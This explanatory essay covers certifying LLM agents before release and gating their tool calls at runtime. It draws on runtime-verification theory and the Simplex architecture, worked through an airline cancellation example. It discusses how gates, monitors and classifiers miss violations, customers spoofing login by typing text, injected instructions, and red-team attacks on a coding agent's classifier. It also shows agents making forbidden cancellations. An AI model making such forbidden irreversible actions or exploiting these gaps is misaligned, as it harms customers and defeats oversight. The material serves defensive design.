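# Keeping the pre-deployment evaluation of AI agents consistent with the checks that gate their actions at runtime

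## What does it mean to certify an agent, and what does it mean to gate its actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The organisation that runs one usually checks it twice. Before release, people test the agent and decide from the evidence whether it may go into service. This decision is certification, whether or not a law requires it. After release, a runtime gate inspects each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and allows, blocks or changes it, or refers it to a person. The two checks often apply the same rules, but different people tend to build them, at different times and from different information, and nothing ensures that they agree. The gate may block much of the legitimate work of an agent that did well in testing. An agent may also pass both checks and still do something the organisation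 forbade, because both contain the same mistake.

### From text to action

An LLM on its own produces only text. It acts through tool calls, which OpenAI's *Function calling* describes from the programmer's side. The developer gives the model a list of functions and their inputs. The model replies with structured data that names a function and fills in its inputs. The developer's code then runs the function and returns the result to the model, which may call another. A gate can act between the proposal and execution of a call because nothing outside the conversation changes until the developer's code runs.

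An agent's actions are easy to confuse with its sentences, because agents also describe what they do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". Whether the customer has a flight depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A false sentence can do harm only if somebody believes it, and a later sentence can correct it, whereas a payment moves money whatever anyone believes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists a misconfigured deployment and an unauthorised transaction among the irreversible effects an agent's plan can have. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions more finely into reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for the effect) and irreversible, and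 calls for stricter checks on actions that are harder to undo.

### One agent, from test suite to live service

Suppose an airline puts a service agent on its website. The agent can look up, change and cancel bookings. The airline permits a call to `cancel_booking` only if the customer has authenticated and either the fare is refundable or the booking is under 24 hours old. Write *A* for "the customer has authenticated", *R* for "the fare is refundable" and *t* for the hours since booking. A cancellation is then permissible exactly when

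$$A \wedge (R \vee t < 24).$$

The airline is invented, but the rule is ordinary. Northwestern University's *Airline Flex Cancellation Policies* gives travellers the same 24 hours to cancel without penalty. A requirement like this, precise enough for a program to check, is called a specification.

A logged-in customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket she bought 30 hours ago. The agent looks up the booking, receives the fare type and the time of purchase, and calls `cancel_booking` anyway. The trace is the ordered record of her messages, the agent's replies, the tool calls and their results.

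If this happens before release, the developer's engineers deal with it. They made up the customer, so they know that the booking should still be in the database at the end. In Anthropic's vocabulary, the test case is a task, each attempt at it is a trial, and the logic that scores the trace or the final state is a grader. A grader can be a few lines of code, another language model or a person. Code is quick and cheap but brittle, while people are slow and expensive, but their judgments are the standard for the other two. Repeated trials matter because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The suite also needs tasks in which the agent should cancel, because an agent that never cancelled anything would get full marks on a suite made up only of forbidden cancellations. If a result looks odd,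 the engineers can read the trace, fix the task and run everything again the next day.

Somebody else often decides whether to release the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between the agent's developer, who builds the test environments and grading methods, and the deployer (here the airline), who sets the criteria for release and chooses how much autonomy to grant. Outside evaluators then verify independently that the agent meets those criteria. Whoever approves the release relies on pass rates and has no customer waiting for the answer. They infer that because the agent behaved acceptably with a sample of made-up customers, it will probably behave acceptably with real ones, though nobody has yet judged the cancellation of any real booking.

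At runtime, by contrast, the gate has one real call to judge, no answer key and very little time. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for such gates, sets out what a gate receives before a tool runs: the tool's name, the arguments of the call, and a snapshot of the session supplied by the host application. A policy program then returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate. Each evaluation is independent, so the snapshot has to include any information about earlier events that the policy requires. If the airline's software leaves out the time of purchase, no policy can apply the 24-hour rule. The gate must also distinguish facts by their origin. The gate in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) separates text that a user typed from text that a tool returned. The airline's gate would need to do the same, or a customer could make *A* true by typing "I have already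 logged in".

A gate runs outside the model. This is more complicated than putting the rule in the agent's instructions, but Microsoft argues that instructions cannot bind the model because they sit in the same stream of text as the customer's messages and any retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have written. Bhadane and colleagues add a further barrier by keeping the credentials away from the agent. Only the connector that performs the action holds them, and it must obtain current permission before doing anything consequential.

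Some calls need less scrutiny. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. An application might then automatically approve a lookup from a trusted server but ask for confirmation before a deletion. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a gate that intercepts only calls that change data and judges them against the dialogue so far.

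A person clicking "approve" is also a gate, but one with less time and attention for each decision than a committee reviewing an agent for release. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they get. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The size of the gap between the testers and the classifier calls for some caution, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic has a product to promote.

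A monitor is a program that reads an execution as it happens and reports whether a requirement still holds. It does not decide what to do about a violation. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical loop, in which the monitor adds the latest event to the trace and evaluates every safety property against the trace so far. A violation triggers a pause, a rollback or an escalation, and after an inconclusive verdict, monitoring continues. A gate acts on these verdicts, but it can block a call only if the monitor receives the proposed call before it runs. A monitor that reads only completed events will report the forbidden cancellation after the customer has lost her seat.

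After the conversation ends, the airline may want to know how it went, but it still has no answer key. Operators therefore commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and returns pass or fail. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an episode from an airline test environment that closely resembles the invented one. The agent made a cancellation that the policy forbade. The episode failed when scored against the answer key, but the LLM judge passed it because the conversation had ended politely and smoothly. A rule of a few lines also caught the error by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. However, the rule relied on the answer key to determine whether the task called for a change, so a live airline could not run it as it stands.

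### Four ways to relate the two checks

Engineers had to combine evidence gathered before deployment with control at runtime well before LLMs existed. Control engineering produced the Simplex architecture, in which a simple fallback controller takes over from an advanced one while the system can still recover. Reinforcement learning, where programs learn from trial and reward, produced shielding, which restricts the learner to actions that keep safety achievable. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes both as the closest technical predecessors of its scheme for AI agents. Runtime verification, which checks a program's execution against a specification as it runs, comes from software engineering.

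The airline's most direct option is to run the same check in testing and in production. It writes the cancellation rule once, as a function, applies that function to every trace in the test suite, and puts it in front of `cancel_booking` in production. The release evidence then covers the same code that will gate live actions, and an engineer can reproduce any disputed refusal by replaying the trace. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a trial of this on an airline benchmark. One ruleset, running live, refused 33 calls, 14 of them ineligible cancellations. Replayed over the 100 recorded transcripts, it found no forbidden change that had got through. This suggests the gate was connected correctly, but the result was almost guaranteed because the same rules had already filtered those calls. The better evidence is that the ruleset blocked none of the 49 data-changing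 actions in the benchmark's reference solutions. A fixed ruleset also permits mathematical proof, which can establish guarantees that no number of test conversations could. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy for which a verifier proved that seven safety invariants hold over every finite sequence of actions the policy allows.

A single function may be too narrow for both testing and gating. Tests need awkward customers, long conversations and unexpected sequences of requests, while a gate must return a quick decision on one call. The airline could therefore derive two different checks from one specification. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* illustrates the possible benefit with a demonstration bank that required staff to verify authorisation before anyone read or changed a sensitive customer's data. The bank's agent already had a sound gate for deposit accounts. From the general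 requirement, a tool generated test conversations about loans, brokerage and client records as well, and these revealed that the newer services never called the gate. Replaying the deposit check over deposit conversations would have missed this. The developers then wrote one runtime rule from the same requirement and applied it across all the services. The tests and the rule took different forms, but people could correct either by comparing it with the written requirement.

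While a customer waits, a gate cannot retest qualities such as sound judgement over a long conversation, but it can check the assumptions behind the certificate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats a certificate as a bound δ on the rate of failure that holds within a stated range of conditions ε. When conditions leave that range, a monitor can switch from the system to a safe fallback, which for the airline might be a human clerk. The conditions include the agent's own components. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes comparing digital fingerprints of the running model, instructions, tools and other components with those of the declared version, which would expose a swapped model even if its answers looked fine. A single approval also depends on conditions that can change. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurance agent with authority up to $5,000 approves a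 payout of $4,800, but before the money moves a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval, though correct when given, can no longer be used. The airline has the same problem if the gate clears the cancellation of a booking that is 23 hours and 55 minutes old, but the cancellation goes through ten minutes later, when the booking is more than 24 hours old.

If a test suite and a runtime gate are built from the same specification, neither will catch an error in it, which is the case for deliberately making them independent. Suppose the developer's code misreads time zones and makes every booking look two hours newer than it is. A 25-hour-old booking appears to be 23 hours old, so the test suite marks its cancellation as correct and a gate with the same code allows it. If a second team had written the gate from the airline's contract terms and billing records, the gate would have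 a fair chance of refusing. Real tests contain such errors. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of an airline benchmark's 50 tasks. The others were removed for faults, including answer keys in which the agent cancels flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. A gate built from those keys would have allowed those cancellations in production. Independence also guards against tuning a check to the cases used to test it. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it against the attacks that Apollo shared. Apollo then retested it on a set that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic could not have fitted the classifier to that set, so the improvement is evidence about new attacks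 as well as disclosed ones.

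## Which requirements can be checked before an action, and which only afterwards?

The airline's cancellation rule suits a gate because every fact it mentions exists when the agent calls `cancel_booking`. An airline also wants things of an agent that no single call can settle. Take four requirements:

1. The agent never makes an ineligible cancellation.
2. The agent eventually resolves every customer request.
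3. Fewer than 1% of conversations contain a forbidden write (a change to the data that policy rules out).
4. The agent treats similar customers alike.

Testers can gather evidence on all four before release. A gate can enforce the first exactly, but the others only in an altered form. Computer scientists worked out most of the mathematical reasons for this between 1985 and 2011 for ordinary programs. Their results also apply to LLM agents because they concern traces, regardless of what produces them.

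### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set of traces. A program has the property if all its possible traces are in the set. They make every trace infinite by repeating the final state of any run that ends, so the definition covers both finite and endless runs.

A property *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite opening that is already beyond repair. Writing $\sigma_{\le i}$ for the first *i* steps of a trace σ, and τ for any continuation:

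$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

Requirement 1 fits because once the agent has cancelled the 30-hour-old non-refundable ticket, no later event removes that cancellation from the trace. Even if the airline repaired the harm by rebooking the customer within the hour, the agent would still have violated the requirement.

A liveness property is one that no finite opening α can rule out:

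$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \tau:\ \alpha\tau \in P.$$

Requirement 2 is of this kind. A customer who has waited three days may still get an answer on the fourth.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given *P*, let $\bar P$ contain every trace whose finite openings each have a continuation in *P*. This is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. Let *L* contain every trace except those in $\bar P$ but outside *P*. The intersection of $\bar P$ and *L* is then *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite opening has a continuation in *L*. If an opening has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, all its continuations are outside $\bar P$ and therefore in *L*.

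$\bar P$, the safety half, is the part that a gate designer can use. "Resolve every request and never make an ineligible cancellation" splits into a ban on ineligible cancellations, which a gate can enforce, and a requirement to resolve every request, which it cannot. For requirement 2 alone, $\bar P$ contains every possible trace, so it forbids nothing.

### Satisfied, violated, undecided so far

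A monitor on a live conversation can check only the part of the trace that has happened so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation can satisfy the requirement, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise. Consider the rule "no cancellation until the customer logs in". If the login comes first, the rule is satisfied for good and the monitor can stop. If a cancellation comes first, the rule is violated. Until either happens, the verdict is undecided.

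In a conversation without violations, the verdict on requirement 1 stays "undecided", because the agent could still make an ineligible cancellation. A gate therefore has to allow actions when the verdict is "undecided", or it would block every action. For requirement 2, the same policy never blocks an action, because the verdict is undecided after every finite conversation.

Requirements like this are common. Bauer and colleagues took 97 usable formulas from a published collection of software specifications, all written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about the order of events. For 43 of them, the monitor built from the formula could only return "undecided". The collection dates from the 1990s and is not about agents, so the proportion may well differ for an airline's requirements.

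Bauer and colleagues also point out that some testers already use monitors. A test oracle that watches a system and checks its behaviour does the same job, although engineers usually write oracles by hand, whereas runtime verification generates monitors from a specification. The same program can therefore often both grade an agent in testing and monitor it at runtime, but it can't necessarily gate the agent's actions. For example, a monitor for "the customer eventually receives a reply" returns "satisfied" as soon as a reply arrives, which is all a tester needs, but it can't make the agent reply.

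### What a gate can prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a mechanism can enforce if it monitors a run step by step and can only halt it. Such a mechanism must evaluate each run on its own, without reference to what the program might have done instead. It must reject a run with a bad opening even if later steps could make up for it, because the run may end before they happen. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Every requirement that a halting gate can enforce is therefore a safety property.

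Schneider's enforcement mechanism is an automaton, a set of states with rules, called transitions, for moving between them. The automaton receives each step before the program takes it. If the current state has a transition for that step, the program proceeds, and otherwise it halts. The airline's automaton needs two states, "not logged in" and "logged in". Only "logged in" has a transition for `cancel_booking`, and that transition requires $R \vee t < 24$.

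A gate cannot enforce every safety property. Suppose the airline replaces requirement 2 with a deadline of ten minutes for each request. This is a safety property because a missed deadline can be identified at a definite moment, but halting the agent does not stop time from passing. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Schneider notes that a limit counted in execution steps is enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. For the airline, though, a gate that enforced the limit by halting the agent at step 19 of 20 would still leave the customer without an answer.

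The theory also assumes that halting is harmless. When halting is harmful, as in a moving vehicle, the gate has to intervene earlier. Shielding addresses this problem.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful mechanism, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one that it did not attempt. It can therefore hold back a series of actions, report each one to the program as successful, and release them all once the series is complete and legal. Suppose the airline requires a refund record for every cancellation. When the agent calls `cancel_booking`, the gate returns "accepted" but holds the call. If the agent then calls `record_refund`, the gate runs both calls. If the agent never does, the cancellation never runs and the customer keeps her seat. A halting gate could not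 enforce this rule exactly, because the next step can still repair a cancellation that lacks a refund record.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, in which an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The empty trace must also be acceptable, and a program must be able to decide whether any given finite trace is. All safety properties qualify, and so do rules about complete transactions. Requirement 2 does not qualify once requests overlap. If a new request always arrives before the agent has closed the previous one, there may never be a moment with no request open, so a gate that waits for such a moment would wait forever even though every customer gets an answer.

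A more practical obstacle is that a gate can't hold an action if the agent needs its result to continue. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it. An LLM agent chooses most of its steps based on earlier results. A gate can hold a cancellation until the refund record arrives, but not a question to the customer or a payment whose confirmation number the next call needs.

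Most gates on agents refuse a call, return an error, and let the agent continue, rather than halting the run or holding actions back. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives conditions under which this is enough to guarantee a safety property. Every effect must pass through the gate. The gate must check each call against the effects completed so far, so that two calls cannot race each other. It must reject every call that would break the property, and a rejection or a gate failure must stop the call. The proof is by induction. The empty sequence of effects satisfies the property, a blocked call leaves the sequence unchanged, and the gate releases a call only if the longer sequence still satisfies the property.

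### Requirements that no single trace can break

Whether requirements 3 and 4 hold depends on how many traces there are of each kind, or on how one trace compares with another, so neither requirement can be defined as a set of traces. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret through some output in one run depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs, which a mechanism monitoring only that run can't observe.

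Testers need repeated trials to estimate the rate of forbidden writes, because a single conversation could contain one even if the rate were 0.1%, or none even if it were 10%. If the rate were 1% or more, the chance that 299 independent trials would all be clean would be at most $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. So 299 clean trials are decent evidence for requirement 3, as long as the real customers resemble the invented ones.

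A gate can keep the rate of forbidden writes within a limit by enforcing a stronger requirement, that there are none at all. Schneider notes that mechanisms for preventing information leaks work this way, by enforcing a safety property that implies the real requirement. This works well when a program can recognise a forbidden write. But an airline is most likely to settle for a rate when a program cannot recognise them, for instance when they are changes that the customer did not really ask for.

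Giving the gate a memory across conversations does not help much. It could keep a running count, which would turn "under 1% at every point so far" into a safety property of one very long trace. The gate would then have to block any forbidden write in the first 100 conversations, but could allow one in the 101st. Nobody wants a gate that detects a forbidden write and allows it because the rate would stay under 1%. The long-run rate would still be undecidable from any finite history, because later conversations could go better or worse.

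For requirement 4, suppose the agent may offer vouchers as a goodwill gesture. Two customers with non-refundable tickets plead the same family emergency, but only the first gets a voucher. Each trace complies with the airline's policy. Testers can look for unequal treatment by running the same conversation many times with only the customer's name changed, and comparing how often each version ends in a voucher. A gate handling the second customer has no such comparison. Even if it could look up the first customer's case, a gate that can only block actions could not supply the voucher that the agent never proposed. The airline could secure equal treatment by having software issue vouchers under a fixed rule based on a short list of facts, but this would remove the agent's discretion.

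| Requirement | Kind | Test before release | Gate during the conversation | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ineligible cancellation | Safety | Apply the rule to every test trace | Apply the same rule to every call | Check that the gate had correct data |
| Every request eventually resolved | Liveness | Check that each test conversation ends in a resolution | Transfer the customer to a clerk after a set number of turns | Count requests still open |
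| Forbidden writes in under 1% of conversations | Hyperproperty (a rate) | Estimate the rate from repeated trials | Block every write that a program can recognise as forbidden | Estimate the rate among real conversations |
| Similar customers treated alike | Hyperproperty (a comparison) | Run matched conversations with one detail changed | Tie the outcome to listed facts by a fixed rule | Compare outcomes between groups of customers |

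The test and the gate apply the same criterion only in the first row. In the other three, the gate enforces a substitute, which the airline also needs to test. An agent that resolves every request in testing may take 40 turns to do so, and a gate that transfers customers after 20 turns would send many of them to a clerk.

### When is a gate consistent with a certificate?

Let Φ be the set of traces that satisfy the certified requirement. Let σ be the trace that the agent would produce with no gate, and *G*(σ) the trace that results with the gate in place. Ligatti and colleagues define two conditions:

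$$\text{soundness: } \forall \sigma:\ G(\sigma) \in \Phi \qquad\qquad \text{transparency: } \forall \sigma \in \Phi:\ G(\sigma) = \sigma.$$

A gate is consistent with the certificate if it is sound, meaning it lets only conforming traces through, and transparent, meaning it leaves conforming traces unchanged. Ligatti and colleagues also allow a looser version of transparency, in which the gate may replace a trace with an equivalent one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a gate that blocks every call prevents all ineligible cancellations and one that allows every call never interferes with a good call.

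Suppose the testers applied the 24-hour rule but the gate's developer, to be careful, set the limit at 23 hours. This gate is sound but not transparent, because it will refuse an eligible customer whose non-refundable booking is 23 and a half hours old. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original safety property, though the strictest policy forbids everything. The certificate's finding on ineligible cancellations therefore still holds, but if the testers ran the agent without the gate, its finding on how many customers the agent serves successfully does not. They also have no evidence of what the agent does after a wrongful refusal. It might apologise, retry the call repeatedly, or look for another tool to do the same thing.

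Only for safety properties can a gate err on the strict side without endangering anything except convenience. A false block can leave a request unresolved for good, which breaks requirement 2. It can also break requirement 4. Schneider points out that a set of runs may satisfy an information-flow policy while a subset of it does not, and the same is true of equal treatment. If the gate's login check fails more often on names with accents, the airline will treat similar customers differently even though the agent did not.

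Now suppose the gate checks only that the customer has logged in, and ignores the fare and the time. It is transparent, because it doesn't block eligible cancellations, but unsound, because it also allows ineligible ones. The failure rate in production then depends on how often the agent attempts an ineligible cancellation. Ordinary testing may miss the problem, because a lax gate and a sound one produce identical results if the agent attempts no forbidden calls during the test suite. Testers therefore have to send forbidden calls to the gate directly.

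A gate can also be too strict in one respect and too lax in another, and adding a second gate fixes only the laxity. According to Schneider, mechanisms that run in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so an action must satisfy all of them. Each new gate can therefore catch violations that the others miss, but it can't allow an action that another gate has wrongly blocked.

Before comparing the two checks, the airline has to decide whether the trace includes blocked attempts. If the agent attempts an ineligible cancellation and the gate blocks it, the agent will fail a test that scores attempts but pass one that scores completed effects. Both choices are defensible, since the first measures the agent and the second measures the agent and gate together, but the certificate should state which was used. Ferrando shows that the choice also affects the gate. A monitor for "no forbidden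 attempt, ever" stays in violation after the first blocked call, so a gate that relies on it will block every later call, including legitimate ones. Ferrando instead proposes a gate that checks each new call against the relevant history, with a separate audit monitor to record failed attempts.

### Same rule, different information

A gate has to judge without the grader's answer key and before the trace is complete. Ferrando gives the exact condition under which such a limited view is enough. Let *obs*(τ) be what the gate receives of a history τ, and *b*(τ) the correct answer for that history. A gate that always answers correctly can exist if and only if, for all histories that can occur,

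$$obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau').$$

If two histories look the same to the gate and call for different answers, it must get one of them wrong.

Ferrando demonstrated this with a workflow that may send an incident report only after an approval for that same incident. The scripted runs contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With approvals matched to incidents, the gates blocked the six unsafe requests and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the incident labels, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. When the approval rule's monitor received events only from the reporting tool, it had no record of approvals, and the system blocked both legitimate reports. The approval rule was the same throughout, but missing information made the gate too lax in one case and too strict in the other. The eight scripted requests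 don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they show that a shared rule does not guarantee consistent checks.

A test whose answer key covers only the final database can also differ from a runtime gate in which errors it catches. If the agent cancels the wrong booking, notices, and restores it, the test passes, although a gate applying the cancellation rule might have blocked the first step. If the agent never makes a cancellation to which the customer was entitled, the test fails, but the gate had no action to check. "The database ends up correct" is not a safety property, because the agent can often still correct a wrong database. An airline that wants to use such a test as a gate has to decide which intermediate changes to tolerate, because the answer key specifies only the final state.

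### Facts that arrive too late for the gate

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks is adequate because the information needed for safe operation becomes available at different times. They divide safe operation into three checks, which they illustrate with a care-home robot. In their account, the information needed to check that the plan fits the user's intentions and the organisation's policy exists before the robot observes anything. The information needed to check that the world is in a state for which the system has approval to act exists only once the sensors report, and the information needed to check that the robot's movement stays safe exists only while it moves. Two runs with the same plan can differ in whether Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so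 no check of the plan alone can be right about both runs. They conclude that an adequate design needs at least three independently certified stages.

The premise about information is correct, and is Ferrando's condition applied to time. The conclusion about three stages is weaker than it looks, because the proof counts a single component that performs its checks at different moments as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. Under that definition, any single gate that worked would count as three layers, so no counterexample is possible. Separate reporting by each stage is still useful for auditing, because without it an outside evaluator can't estimate a failure rate for each stage.

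Bensalem and colleagues require the check on intent and policy to finish before any observation of the world, arguing that physical actions are often irreversible. This argument does not fit the airline well either, because the airline's policy refers to the fare and the time of booking, which the agent has to look up. The check must come before the irreversible action, but it can follow any number of harmless observations. Since the lookup changes nothing, one gate can wait for it and then check the login, the fare and the time together, immediately before the cancellation.

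The third stage may not be needed. The proof assumes that an action can go wrong partway through even if conditions were right at the start. That is true of a robot arm, and of a software update that spreads across thousands of machines over an hour. A database write that either completes in full or has no effect is much less likely to fail this way.

Some facts arrive too late for any gate to use, but a system can try to predict them. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes that LLMs suggest likely continuations of a trace, which a formally constructed monitor would then assess for the risk of a violation. Such a forecast could justify referring a suspicious cancellation to a clerk. However, a gate that blocks on a forecast will sometimes block a trace that would have conformed, so it loses transparency. Forecasts will also miss some violations. If the account holder reports a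 week later that somebody had stolen her password, no check at the time of the cancellation could have used that report, and what matters then is whether the airline can still give her the seat back.

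## How does the Simplex architecture connect what was verified to what is switched at runtime?

The airline's gate can allow a mistaken cancellation if the airline can still give the customer her seat back. It only has to block cancellations that would make that impossible. Control engineers have applied this idea since the 1990s in the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the machine. A simple baseline controller, which engineers have proved safe, is the fallback. A decision module keeps checking whether the baseline could still return the machine to safe operation, and switches to it while that is still possible.

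Simplex was originally designed to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the problems with the standard protection against faults, which was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. The copies share the same bugs, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If a minority of the computers run the new program, the rest outvote it however good it is, and if a majority run it, its bugs affect the output. Simplex instead lets the new program control the equipment as long as the equipment stays within limits. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls unless something keeps correcting it, while audience members rewrote the control software. According to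 Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

### Judging a command by what remains possible after it

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a faster and more complicated program. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items in the list but not to add, delete or alter any, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is correct even when the fast program fails.

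Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often no program can tell whether a command is correct. Sha argues that a command of unknown quality is still safe to carry out if the baseline could keep the machine stable afterwards. Sha also applies this argument to components that are not software, such as a surgical patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

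Building several advanced controllers and comparing them instead would leave less effort for each. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same title, gives a rough model in which a program of complexity *C*, built with effort *E*, works with probability $e^{-C/E}$. With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, a single program works about 90% of the time. If three teams split the same effort, each program works 74% of the time, and at least two of the three work 83% of the time, even if their faults are independent. A program a tenth as complex would reach 97% with a third of the effort. The formula is an assumption, but it shows why Sha put the effort into one simple component.

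### The recoverable set and the switching rule

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call a state recoverable if the baseline could take over there and keep the system safe forever. The definition has no time limit because nobody knows in advance how long the baseline will need to overcome the system's momentum. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, and let Reach(*x*) be every state that the system could enter from *x* before the next decision, with the advanced controller in charge. The decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge only if

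$$\text{Reach}(x) \subseteq R,$$

and otherwise hands over to the baseline at once.

The proof that this works is by induction. The system starts in *R*. At each decision, if every reachable state is in *R*, the system will still be in *R* at the next decision. Otherwise, the baseline takes over from the current state, which is in *R*, so by definition it keeps the system safe. Yang and colleagues use a slightly more permissive version, in which the system must stay safe until the next decision but needs to be recoverable only at that decision. Neither version requires any assumption about the quality of the advanced controller.

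For example, suppose a cart is heading for a wall at 10 m/s. The baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the decision module acts every 0.1 s. At speed *v* the cart needs $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$ metres to stop, so a state with the wall *d* metres away is recoverable if $d \ge v^2/10$. At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 10 m.

The decision module cannot wait until the wall is 10 m away, because the cart may speed up before the next decision. In 0.1 s it could travel 1 m at its present speed and another 0.01 m from accelerating, and reach 10.2 m/s. The handover must therefore happen if the wall is closer than

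$$1 + 0.01 + \frac{10.2^2}{10} \approx 11.41 \text{ m}.$$

The runtime check has to be stricter than the certified requirement, which is "never hit the wall". If the decision module refused only commands that would hit the wall within the next 0.1 s, it would first intervene about a metre from the wall. The baseline would then brake as hard as it could, and the cart would still hit the wall at about 9.5 m/s. Switching at 10 m is better but also fails. A cart 10.05 m away would pass the check, accelerate, reach the next decision 9.04 m away at 10.2 m/s, and then hit the wall at about 3.7 m/s even with full braking. Engineers can calculate how much stricter the check must be from the braking power, the worst-case acceleration and the time between decisions. The guarantee fails if the brakes are weaker than the calculation assumed.

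In the terms used earlier, this gate is sound but not fully transparent. Suppose the wall is 11.2 m away and the advanced controller commands a constant speed. The wall would be 10.2 m away at the next decision, which leaves room to stop, but the advanced controller still loses control because 11.2 m is below the 11.41 m threshold. Yang and colleagues reduce such false blocks by having the decision module read the command as well as the state, so that it can calculate the effect of that command instead of assuming the worst one. Making decisions more often also reduces false blocks. If the decision module acted only once a second, the handover would have to come at 25.4 m.

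A fallback that acts can also enforce a deadline, which a gate that can only halt the agent cannot. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), a small rover must visit all its destinations within a set time. Simplex can enforce this deadline as long as the baseline controller could still finish the route in time. The rover must also never run out of power. Its fallback for this requirement is to return to the last charging station, so it must turn back while the battery still holds enough energy for the trip.

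The rover's mission planner and navigation software each have an advanced and a baseline controller. Only the navigation baseline guarantees that the way back will use no more energy than the way out. If the planner switches to its baseline and sends the rover to the charging station while the advanced navigation controller keeps steering, the rover may take a longer route and run out of charge. Phan and colleagues therefore make the two components switch together. An organisation that puts a separate gate on each of an agent's tools could face the same problem, because one tool's fallback may rely on behaviour that only another tool's fallback guarantees.

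### Computing the recoverable set

The cart's recoverable set fits in one formula because the cart has two state variables and one way to stop. For larger systems that behave linearly under the baseline, engineers use a Lyapunov function. Such a system follows $\dot x = Ax$, where *x* lists how far each variable is from its target. The Lyapunov function, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases along every path the system can take under the baseline. The states with $V \le 1$ therefore form an ellipsoid that the system cannot leave while the baseline is in control. If the ellipsoid lies within the safety limits, every state in it is recoverable.

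To find the largest such ellipsoid, write each safety limit as $a_k^\top x \le 1$ and let $Q = P^{-1}$. The problem is then

$$\max_{Q \succ 0}\ \log\det Q \quad \text{subject to} \quad AQ + QA^\top \prec 0, \qquad a_k^\top Q\, a_k \le 1 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The first constraint makes *V* decrease, the second keeps the ellipsoid inside every limit, and the objective maximizes its volume. Standard solvers solve this problem quickly. The result is safe but conservative, because the safety limits form a shape with flat sides and corners, and an ellipsoid leaves the corners out. The decision module will therefore take control away in some states from which the baseline could have recovered.

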